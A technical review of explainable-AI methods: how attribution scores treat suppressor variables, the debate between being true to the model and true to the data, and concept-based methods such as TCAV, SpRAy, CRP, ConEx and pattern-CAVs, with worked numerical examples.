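1. People use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, to discover something about the data, or to find something worth changing. For all these purposes, they assume that an important feature is statistically associated with the target.
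2. A suppressor has no such association.
3. Most attribution methods give suppressors nonzero scores.
4. A nonzero score from these methods therefore doesn't show that a feature is associated with the target, and can't by itself support the usual conclusions.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call the requirement in the first step the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives nonzero scores only to features that, taken alone, are associated with the target. They consider the property necessary for the purposes listed, but not sufficient.

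The second step is true by definition and the third can be settled by calculation, so the real dispute is about the first.

### The calculation with two features

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do in a small example:

x₁ = y + η₁,  x₂ = η₂

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ follow a normal distribution with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only x₁ contains information about the label. The best classifier is linear, and if its weight vector has length 1, the weights are

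w₁ = α,  w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂,  with α = 1/√(1 + (c · s₁/s₂)²)

If the correlation is 0.5 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are about 0.85 and −0.53. Including x₂ lowers the error rate from about 13% to 10%. The table shows the scores that several methods give for this classifier. Scores that depend on the input are for (1.5, 1), where the output is 0.73.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
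| Gradient; LIME, up to scale | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Basic rule of LRP; integrated gradients from zero; marginal Shapley values | 1.27 | −0.53 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.94 | −0.21 |
| Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.62 | 0.39 |
| Pixel flipping: rise in squared error | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Permutation importance: rise in squared error | 1.98 | 0.29 |
| Pattern: covariance with the output | 1.35 | 0 |
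| PatternAttribution | 0.73 | 0 |

Marginal Shapley values ignore the known features when filling in absent ones, while conditional Shapley values average over cases that match the known features. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the data set and measures how much worse the predictions become.

Researchers also use pixel flipping to judge heatmaps. For a linear model, its simplest version sets a feature's weight to zero. Doing this for x₂ raises the mean squared error by α²c²s₁², or about 0.14, so a heatmap that credits x₂, the suppressor, looks more faithful than one that gives it nothing.

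Besides the pattern methods, marginal plots and a measure called FIRM also passed. Marginal plots show the average output for each value of a feature, which for x₂ is always zero. FIRM measures how much this average varies, so it is zero too. Shapley values computed from the share of variance explained passed when Wilming and colleagues used a single model, but not when they fitted a new model for each group of features. Wilming and colleagues attribute the successes to the use of statistics from the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since conditional Shapley values also use those statistics and still credit x₂.

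Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can have the largest weight, as it did in the neuroimaging example.

A cleverer analysis of the model alone couldn't tell whether x₂ is a suppressor either. Suppose the two noise terms were independent, with the same variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and x₂ averaged −0.4 in one class and 0.4 in the other. The best classifier would again have weights of about 0.85 and −0.53, but x₂ would now be informative. A method that sees only the classifier and one input has to give the same scores in both situations.

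### A benchmark, and a test on brain recordings

The group had already tested a larger set of methods on data with known answers. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 sets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that determined the class was in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor was in the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers, which classified the images almost perfectly when the signal was strongest, and scored how well each method ranked the signal pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

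The pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1. SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well, while LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. In one set of images that Wilming and colleagues show, LRP and permutation importance gave much less credit to the lower left corner, which contained only signal, than to the upper right corner, which contained only distractor.

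The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, so it assumes the first step of the argument and can't support it. It also suits the pattern methods because the signal is in the same place in every image. The results show that suppressors affect complete methods as implemented in standard software, not just formulas for two features. The researchers concede that it is hard to estimate how often this happens with real data.

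Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples in Haufe's original neuroimaging paper were specific cases with weak signals. They took a five-minute recording from electrodes implanted in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient, divided it into trials of two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that received it, from 2 to all 38 usable ones. The noise was therefore real, but they knew which electrodes contained the signal.

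Misleading weights were less common than the earlier work had suggested. The two linear classifiers tested gave weight to the wrong electrodes only when the signal was weak, and in most cases those electrodes were unlikely to rank among the top ten. Testing each electrode separately, which should in principle avoid suppressors, produced false positives when the signal was strong.

This is good evidence that suppressors don't always get large weights. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda didn't vary how the noise was correlated between electrodes, and suppression depends on that correlation. They also acknowledge that it isn't easy to tell whether a given study's signal is strong enough to trust its weights.

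### The model does use the suppressor

The best reply to Wilming and Haufe is that an attribution is supposed to explain the model, and the model uses the suppressor. Changing x₂ alone changes the output, so an explanation that omits x₂ is incomplete. This can matter in practice. Suppose that after training, a new measuring device makes the two noise terms independent. The classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 16%, above the 13% it would get from x₁ alone. If the explanation had given x₂ zero attribution, an engineer would have had no reason to check the device.

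Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) state the principle behind this reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number that someone enters into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. To measure a number's contribution, one should therefore imagine changing it while the others keep their usual distribution. This leads to marginal Shapley values, which credit the suppressor but never a feature that the model ignores.

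Haufe and his co-authors answer with an example in which x₁ = y − x₂ and the model computes x₁ + x₂. The output always equals y and is statistically independent of x₂. If x₂ rises by 1 in the world, x₁ falls by 1 and the output stays the same. Changing x₂ affects the output only if someone edits x₂ and leaves x₁ as it was, which creates a combination that doesn't correspond to any real case with that label. They conclude that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature".

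The example shows that the phrase has two meanings, but it doesn't refute the reply, because the computation does include x₂ and would give wrong results if the sensor for x₂ broke. The example does show that "this quantity in the world affects the output" doesn't follow from "this number affects the output", and an ordinary heatmap includes no warning against that inference.

### True to the model or true to the data

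The debate on Shapley values had already produced a similar distinction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that marginal Shapley values are true to the model and conditional ones are true to the data, and supports this with two experiments.

For the first, the researchers trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They then set up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones, because conditional values also credit features that the model ignores.

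The second example used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was of a type that picks a few features from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to related genes that the model had left out. Training a different linear model that shares its weights among correlated features also spread credit, so the choice of model can achieve some of the same effect as the choice of explanation method.

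But an explanation that is true to the data in this sense can still give suppressors nonzero scores. In the table above, conditional Shapley values give x₂ a score of −0.21. If x₂ were 0 instead of 1, its marginal Shapley value would be 0, but its conditional one would be 0.06. The conditional value would be positive because an x₁ of 1.5 leads one to expect a positive x₂, which would have lowered the output. The gene experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated response depended directly on the measured gene activity, so there was no measurement noise for another gene to cancel.

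### What a doctor, an auditor and a scientist need

A doctor who sees that a diagnosis depended heavily on the patient's sex could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease, when the model may only have used it to adjust for a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A doctor who already knows that sex doesn't affect the risk could wrongly conclude that the model can't be trusted. Leaving sex out of the explanation would prevent both errors, but it would also hide that the model needs this information.

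In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) describe a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which of them are associated with the disease, which are needed for the best possible prediction given all the others, and which could be replaced by a particular set of other measurements. A suppressor is not associated with the disease but is needed for the best prediction. According to Ewald and colleagues, the doctor cannot use a single score to answer more than one of these questions.

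An auditor needs the report to include the suppressor and explain its role. Suppose an aptitude test scores one group of job applicants 5 points too low, and a hiring model adds 5 points for members of that group. The attribution gives group membership a nonzero score, which looks like discrimination, but removing this input would let the test's bias into the model's output. The auditor needs to know both that the model uses group membership and whether its output differs between equally capable applicants. An attribution that is true to the model shows only the first.

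An auditor could also use conditional Shapley values to detect when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately left out. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a model predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values also credited body mass index, which the model had never received.

Crediting suppressors does the most harm when a scientist is looking for causes, but excluding them is only a first step. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) consider experiments in which a stimulus affects brain activity. A region's usefulness to a classifier that identifies the stimulus can mislead scientists about whether the stimulus affects that region. If the stimulus affects region A, and region B also affects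 A, then B helps the classifier although the stimulus has no effect on B. If instead the stimulus affects A and A affects B, then B does respond to the stimulus, but it adds nothing once the classifier has the activity of A.

Testing each region separately avoids these errors when the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random. Without randomisation, an association could also come from a confounder. Weichwald and colleagues still consider the classifier useful. They compared both kinds of relevance in recordings of people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The comparison suggested that the instruction affected certain 8 to 14 Hz rhythms directly and some higher brain areas only through other processes, which neither analysis could have shown alone.

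### The call to formalise, and the responses to it

Haufe and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2024, conclude that researchers have been designing algorithms before deciding what they are for. They want researchers to first find out what users need to know, then turn that into a formal problem, design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and finally work on refinements such as robustness.

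They describe a regulator who asks whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a physician who asks whether a model relies on confounded features, and a developer who wants to remove inputs the model doesn't use. They say no single explanation can serve all three. This narrows their original complaint, since the developer is right to count a suppressor as important. The statistical association property is therefore required for some purposes but doesn't define importance in general.

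Afroogh and colleagues repeat the argument with a loan model that uses age only to adjust other variables. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, treats association alone versus association given other features as a central distinction between its methods. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a failure that better handling of suppressors wouldn't fix. In its tests on images, attributions depended mostly on structural properties of the image unrelated to what the model had learned about the target.

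The statistical association property doesn't account for features that are informative only in combination. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent coin tosses and a label that is 1 if exactly one of them is heads. Neither toss alone is informative about the label, but together they determine it. A method with this property must still give both tosses an attribution of zero.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough, and try to allow for combinations without crediting suppressors. Their main example is a blood test for diabetes taken after breakfast. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, on whether the patient has diabetes, Y, and on random noise U:

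G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + U

In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, the average C is 60, and U has a standard deviation of 10. If the reading is 140 and C is 60, the probability of diabetes is 93%. If the reading is the same but C is 100, the probability is 2%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count carbohydrates against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against it.

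The association appears only because the calculation holds G fixed, and both C and Y influence G. Martin and Haufe instead treat the other features as if someone had set them from outside. This cuts G's links to breakfast and diabetes, so C gets a score of zero. Knowing C still makes the glucose reading more informative, but G gets the credit for this. In the coin example, no links need cutting, and each coin gets half the credit.

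The method scores features by what they reveal about the disease, not by how a particular model uses them, so it can't help the engineer with the faulty sensor. It also requires a diagram of which variables cause which. In simulations with linear relationships, an algorithm could recover the diagram from the data, but in general this takes expert knowledge. The method doesn't yet work for photographs, because the same pixel can show different things in different images.

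## Explaining a model by concepts

Because pixels have no fixed meaning, their scores are hard to combine into a general statement about a model. Concept-based methods use terms that people can apply to any image, such as stripes, wheels or a yellow beak. Researchers often contrast them with heatmaps as if concepts always described the whole model and heatmaps a single prediction. But this contrast mixes two separate choices. One is scope, which can be a single prediction or the model's behaviour over many inputs. The other is vocabulary, which can consist of input features or human concepts. All four combinations exist:

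| Scope | Input features | Human concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | LRP | Concept relevance propagation (CRP) |
| Whole model | Clustering of heatmaps (SpRAy) | Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) |

The rows can overlap. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes SpRAy as a mixture of both scopes, because it builds its overview from explanations of single predictions.

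### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered, but not which property of that part. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. The network may have used their colour, their shape or both. Heatmaps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body, so they revealed little about how the network distinguishes between species.

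The problem is clearest when two cues share the same pixels. Delzer and Bender use a version of the handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white. A network can recognise a red zero by its colour or its round shape. Both are properties of the same strokes, so a heatmap with one score per pixel highlights the strokes in either case. The difference matters because a network that relies on colour may mistake a red 7 for a 0.

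### Testing with concept activation vectors

TCAV lets a user ask about a property directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it with the question of how much stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect photographs that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random photographs.
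2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the "zebra" logit rises when the layer's activations move in the direction of the CAV.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

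The rate in step 4 is a directional derivative. If y is the logit, a_i are the layer's activations and v is the CAV, it equals

S(x) = Σ_i v_i · ∂y/∂a_i

Suppose the layer has two neurons, and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). For four zebra photographs, the gradients of the logit are (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The directional derivatives are 2.0, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.1. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

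The score counts a derivative of 0.2 as much as one of 2.0, so a score near 1 means that the concept almost always pushes the logit upwards, but the push may be weak. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the derivatives instead. Like a gradient heatmap, the score measures whether more stripes would raise the logit, not how much the existing stripes contributed to it.

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has no consistent effect. A single run isn't enough, because even a meaningless direction can score far from 0.5. If the layer feeds directly into the logit, for example, the gradient is the same for every photograph,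 so the score is exactly 0 or 1. In one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

Other results were also plausible. The colour red mattered for fire engines and arms mattered for dumbbells, although the researchers had collected only 30 pictures of each concept. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", even though nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

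Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores. For grade 1, the model also responded to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, which fits its tendency to rate mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

Kim et al. tested TCAV against known answers by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom. The caption was supposed to name the object, but in some training sets it was often wrong. They then used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched this measurement. For example, both the scores and the accuracy test showed that all four networks relied more on the picture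 than on the caption for cabs.

Fifty people tried to make the same judgement from heatmaps. They identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. They had this difficulty even though the picture and the caption were in different places and so didn't share pixels. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, so the study doesn't show how people would have done with LRP.

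### Layers and examples

A TCAV score is calculated for one layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could detect colours throughout a network, but detected objects and people better in the higher layers. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) accordingly recommend choosing the layer by the type of concept, with earlier layers for colours and edges and later ones for abstract concepts. The score for the same class and concept can change from layer to layer, so a single reported score may depend on a favourable choice of layer.

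The examples matter even more, because they alone define the concept. If most of the striped objects in the collection are shirts, the CAV may partly represent clothing. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example photographs contained suits.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a classifier can be when it learns a concept only from such side features. They first trained a classifier to detect a concept, such as "horse", in the activations of an image network. They then trained a second classifier whose only "horse" examples were photographs without a horse that the first had mistaken for horse photographs. Averaged over 148 concepts, the first classifier was 81% accurate and the second 74%.

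The directions of the two classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions of "sink" and "toilet". Some resemblance is unavoidable because the first classifier selected the examples for the second. But the accuracy of 74% is enough to show that a classifier can do well without learning the concept.

The t-test doesn't solve this problem because each run uses new random photographs but the same concept examples, so an incidental feature that those examples share can affect the result in all 500 runs. Even with good examples, the weights of a linear classifier may point away from the concept, for the reason known from neuroimaging.

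### Sorting heatmaps to find strategies

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps so that a person can identify a model's strategies without naming a concept in advance. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues developed it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) because reading heatmaps one by one takes too long for large data sets. The method computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks them all to the same small size and links similar ones in a graph. It then divides the graph into clusters. A matrix derived from the graph has about as many eigenvalues near zero as there are well-separated clusters, so the number of small eigenvalues before a jump suggests how many clusters to look for. Finally, a person looks at the clusters and decides what strategy each represents.

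The best-known example is a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It was a Fisher vector model, which summarises small image patches statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. On horses it reached an average precision of 80.5%, almost the same as a deep network's 81.6%. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, and the model had learned to use it. Removing the tag from a horse photograph made the model miss the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the model classify the picture as a horse.

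This is a shortcut, or Clever Hans strategy, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

SpRAy divided the classifier's horse heatmaps into four clusters. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The other two showed the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual heatmaps, so this result confirmed that SpRAy works but wasn't a new discovery.

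SpRAy revealed a new shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the images by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network used as evidence for the class. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

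SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it can split one strategy in two if the cue moves, as the two clusters for the copyright tag show. It can also merge two strategies that use the same pixels. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering the relevance of a deeper layer instead, where separate channels may respond to colour and shape. For the red and white zeros, SpRAy gave two clear groups, one that the model recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape.

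SpRAy did worse on harder data sets. Delzer and Bender tried to use it to label which images contained a shortcut, with about 1,000 images in most cases and very few that broke the misleading correlation. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine data sets, including both versions of a task in which a person's sex was a shortcut for predicting blond hair. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes large collections easier to inspect by turning the intermediate result of the clustering into a two-dimensional map, where a person can look for groups.

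### Relevance for one concept at a time

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) explains a single prediction but separates the contributions of different concepts. It assumes that a channel in a hidden layer stands for a concept, such as fur or a red spot. The backward pass runs as in LRP until it reaches the chosen layer. There, CRP sets the relevance of all other channels to zero before continuing:

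R_i←k = (a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk) · m_k · R_k

Here m_k is 1 for neurons in the chosen channels and 0 for the rest. The other LRP rules work the same way.

The worked example with two hidden neurons shows the effect. Its attribution under the basic rule was (6, −1). Keeping only h₁ gives (2, 1), and keeping only h₂ gives (4, −2). The original attribution is the sum of these two, so it does not show that x₂ contributed positively through h₁ and negatively through h₂. The totals for h₁ and h₂, 3 and 2, are their contributions to the output of 5.

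Achtibat and colleagues used this to separate several concepts for the northern flicker. Channels they called "red spot" and "black eyes" were relevant at the head, while two "dots" channels were relevant on the body. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The analysis also showed that the network had used a bit of red in the tail feathers.

The names came from people, who need example images to judge what a channel stands for. A common way to find these is to search a data set for the images that activate the channel most strongly. But a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues therefore proposed relevance maximisation, which ranks images by the relevance the channel receives for a chosen class:

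T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x)

where the sum runs over all positions in the channel. The same channel can have different examples for different classes, because the network may use it in several ways.

In a test on the ImageNet class "safe", the heatmap of one photograph highlighted a watermark. The images that most strongly activated the responsible channels suggested that these channels responded to white strokes in general, but relevance maximisation showed that the network used them mainly to detect written characters. Searching other classes for one of these channels revealed similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The network also used this channel to detect legitimate cues, such as a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so switching off the whole channel to remove the shortcut could harm other classes.

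In another example, four channels responded to buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while the one for computer keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. From their activations alone, the channels would have seemed redundant.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the extra detail helps people. They trained one network to use a black border around images as a shortcut and another to ignore it, then asked non-experts whether the border had influenced a prediction. A separate group of 25 participants used each explanation method.

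| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants found the CRP explanations the least clear, even though they did best with CRP. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and did worst. The researchers had told everyone which cue to look for, so the study doesn't show how well CRP helps people discover an unknown shortcut.

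CRP also assumes that channels correspond to concepts. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be spread over several channels, in which case no single channel gives the concept's full contribution.

### Saliency maps from concept vectors

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines a CAV, which can represent a concept spread over many channels, with LRP, which shows where the evidence for a prediction lies. A language model lists visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model searches the images for them, so nobody has to collect examples by hand. Discarding attributes that were too rare or covered too little of the object left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

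For each concept, ConEx averages the activations of 100 image segments that show it and subtracts the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. The difference is the concept's CAV. Averaging it over positions gives one weight c_h per channel. These weights produce a map M, with values from 0 to 1, of where the concept appears in a new image. ConEx then multiplies this map by the LRP relevance R_h of the channels associated with the concept:

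importance = M · Σ_h max(0, c_h) · R_h

A position scores highly only if the concept is present there and its channels are relevant to the class. For example, if M is 0.9 and the sum is 2, the score is 1.8. The scores for one image add up to the concept's importance for that prediction, and averaging these totals over all images of a class gives its importance for the class.

ConEx combines the concepts into one heatmap, weighting each by how much the predicted probability falls when its region is masked. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 for inserting important pixels, where higher is better, and 8.5 for deleting them, where lower is better. The best competing method scored 58.0 and 9.5, and Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7. These tests may slightly favor ConEx, since its weighting already measures the effect of removing regions.

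ConEx also did best on artificial birds made of known parts, where researchers can remove a part without leaving an unnatural hole. In a user study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72% of the time, compared with 58% for an older method that finds concepts by clustering image segments. The study tested whether people could recognise the concepts, not whether they could predict the network's output.

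ConEx can locate concepts only in convolutional networks and provides only general explanations for image transformers. Elisha and colleagues also warn that biases in the language model could carry over into the list of concepts.

### What each approach can miss

A concept test can detect only the concepts chosen for it. An auditor might test the horse classifier for "mane", "saddle" and "grass" and get plausible scores for all three without learning about the copyright tag. ConEx has a language model choose the concepts, but a list of attributes for "horse" is unlikely to include a copyright tag either. Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that their explanations exclude spurious correlations, but this would be a weakness in an audit if the model relies on those correlations.

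LRP needs no list and can highlight a tag that nobody expected, but the auditor has to see an image that contains it. If a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, a random sample of ten heatmaps will include none from a tagged photograph about 11% of the time. If only one photograph in a hundred had it, a sample of 100 would include none 37% of the time. SpRAy reduces this risk by processing every image, but a rare shortcut may not form a visible cluster.

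One suspicious heatmap also doesn't establish a general rule. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat heatmaps, one of which has brighter ears. To find out how important ears are for recognising cats, someone would have to examine many more pictures and decide what counts as an ear in each. A TCAV score summarises the influence of ears across the whole class in one number, provided that the CAV really represents ears.

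Researchers can therefore use the two approaches in sequence. They can find a suspicious cue with heatmaps or SpRAy, then check with a concept test how widely the model relies on it. A more direct check for a copyright tag is to paste it into other photographs and see whether the prediction changes. This is harder for a cue such as a person's sex, which involves many features of a face at once. A direction in the network's activations is more useful for such cues, and its accuracy matters most there.

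## Two ways to estimate the direction of a concept

The standard CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier, which makes it a filter in the neuroimaging sense. It combines neurons to best predict whether an image shows the concept, so it can have the weakness that Haufe and colleagues found in brain maps, where large weights sometimes only cancel noise. Pahde and colleagues made this connection in 2022. They call the standard vector a filter-CAV and propose using a pattern-CAV instead, which describes how the neurons' activations change when the concept appears.

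### Predicting the label or predicting the activations

Let a be the activations of one layer for one image, and let t be the concept label, 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Ridge regression is one way to compute a filter-CAV. It predicts the label from the activations:

minimise over h and b: Σ (t − hᵀa − b)² + λ‖h‖²

The sum runs over all example images. The vector h is the CAV, b is a constant, and λ determines how strongly the method penalises large weights. Most researchers instead use a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups.

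The pattern-CAV reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the label:

minimise over h and b: Σ ‖a − t·h − b‖²

Here b contains one constant per neuron. Because the label is the only predictor, the problem splits into a separate regression for each neuron, whose slope is the neuron's covariance with the label divided by the label's variance. Together, the slopes are

h = cov[a, t] / var(t)

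This is the covariance formula from neuroimaging, with the concept label in place of the extracted signal. It has no λ to tune. Each neuron's entry is computed independently of the other neurons, so a neuron can't get a large value just for cancelling noise.

For yes-or-no labels, the formula reduces to a difference of means. Let p be the share of examples that show the concept, m₁ their average activations, m₀ the average activations of the other examples, and ā the average over all of them. The average label is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The covariance is the average of (a − ā)(t − p), to which the two groups contribute one term each:

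cov[a, t] = p · (1 − p)(m₁ − ā) + (1 − p) · (−p)(m₀ − ā) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Dividing by the variance gives

h = m₁ − m₀

Labels of 1 and −1 would give half this vector, which points the same way. The CAVs in ConEx are therefore pattern-CAVs too.

### How a distractor tilts the weights

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the concept adds (1, 0) to their activations. Each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. In addition, a distractor such as the brightness of the background adds noise with a variance of 1 along (sin 45°, cos 45°), or about (0.71, 0.71). The distractor is unrelated to the concept. Within each group of images, the covariance matrix is

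Σ = [[0.6, 0.5], [0.5, 0.6]]

The best linear weights are the inverse of this matrix times the difference of means. Up to a constant factor, this gives

w = [[0.6, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.6]] · (1, 0) = (0.6, −0.5)

These weights are proportional to (1, −0.83), 40 degrees from the concept's direction. The distractor averages out in both groups, so the difference of means stays at (1, 0).

As in the neuroimaging example, the tilt helps classification. It lowers the variance within each group from 0.60 to 0.18 and, if the groups are the same size, the error rate from 26% to 12%. But moving along the tilted vector lowers the second neuron's activation, and adding the concept never lowers it.

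For a distractor along (sin τ, cos τ) and independent noise of variance σ², Pahde and colleagues derive the ratio of the two weights:

w₂ / w₁ = −sin τ · cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

The tilt is zero when the distractor is parallel or perpendicular to the concept. With σ² = 0.1, the tilt peaks at 56 degrees, when the distractor is 17 degrees from the concept.

The paper also proves that lower variance improves the expected fit of logistic regression and, with enough examples, the expected margin of an SVM. The SVM proof applies only when a straight line separates the two groups perfectly. With normally distributed noise in two dimensions, perfect separation becomes less likely as the number of examples grows, so the logistic regression proof is more convincing.

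### What happens when a neuron changes scale

Some neurons have much larger activations than others. Pahde and colleagues tested how this affects the filter-CAV by multiplying the first activation in a two-dimensional example by 1,000. The concept still lay along (1, 0), but the filter-CAV turned far away from that direction.

Logistic regression without a penalty keeps the product of weight and activation the same, so if the activation grows by a factor of 1,000, the weight shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a small estimation error produces the filter (1, 0.01), which is less than one degree off. After rescaling, the filter becomes (0.001, 0.01), which is 84 degrees off. The corresponding entry of the pattern-CAV grows by a factor of 1,000, as does the concept's effect on the neuron.

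The pattern-CAV is equivariant under feature scaling, meaning that it changes with the features. Pahde and colleagues describe it as "invariant under feature scaling", but their appendix shows this change. If a concept raises the activations of two neurons equally, its pattern-CAV is (1, 1). Multiplying the first activation by 10 turns this into (10, 1), a rotation of 39 degrees. The new vector is correct because the concept's effect on the activations has changed in the same way.

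Even the measured accuracy of a pattern-CAV can depend on the scale. If the true direction is (1, 1) and the estimate is (1, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.994. After the same change of scale, the similarity rises to 0.9998 because the first neuron now dominates both vectors.

### Alignment with a known direction

To compare the two kinds of CAV in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose true direction they could measure, so they used three data sets in which they controlled the concept.

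| Data set | Task | Concept | Images with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Diagnose skin lesions | A printed timestamp | 1% of the melanoma images |
| Pediatric Bone Age | Estimate age from X-rays of hands | Increased brightness | 20% of the images in one age group |
| FunnyBirds | Classify artificial birds | A part with a certain shape and colour | All birds of the class that the part defines |

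Each image has two versions, one with the concept and one without. Subtracting the activations of the second from those of the first gives the true direction for that image. For the birds, removing the concept meant replacing the part that defines the class with another chosen at random. The alignment score is the CAV's cosine similarity with these directions, averaged over the images.

The pattern-CAV was significantly better aligned than the filter-CAV from an SVM in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three data sets. The filter-CAV was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed the same trends, as did filters from three other linear classifiers. Pahde and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper also includes a vision transformer.

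Rescaling the features before training, which Pahde and colleagues say researchers often skip, improved the filter-CAVs. But on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the pattern-CAV still performed better with every kind of preprocessing they tried. They also looked at the neurons with the largest entries in each timestamp vector. The pattern-CAV's neurons responded to the timestamp, while some of the filter-CAV's responded to other things.

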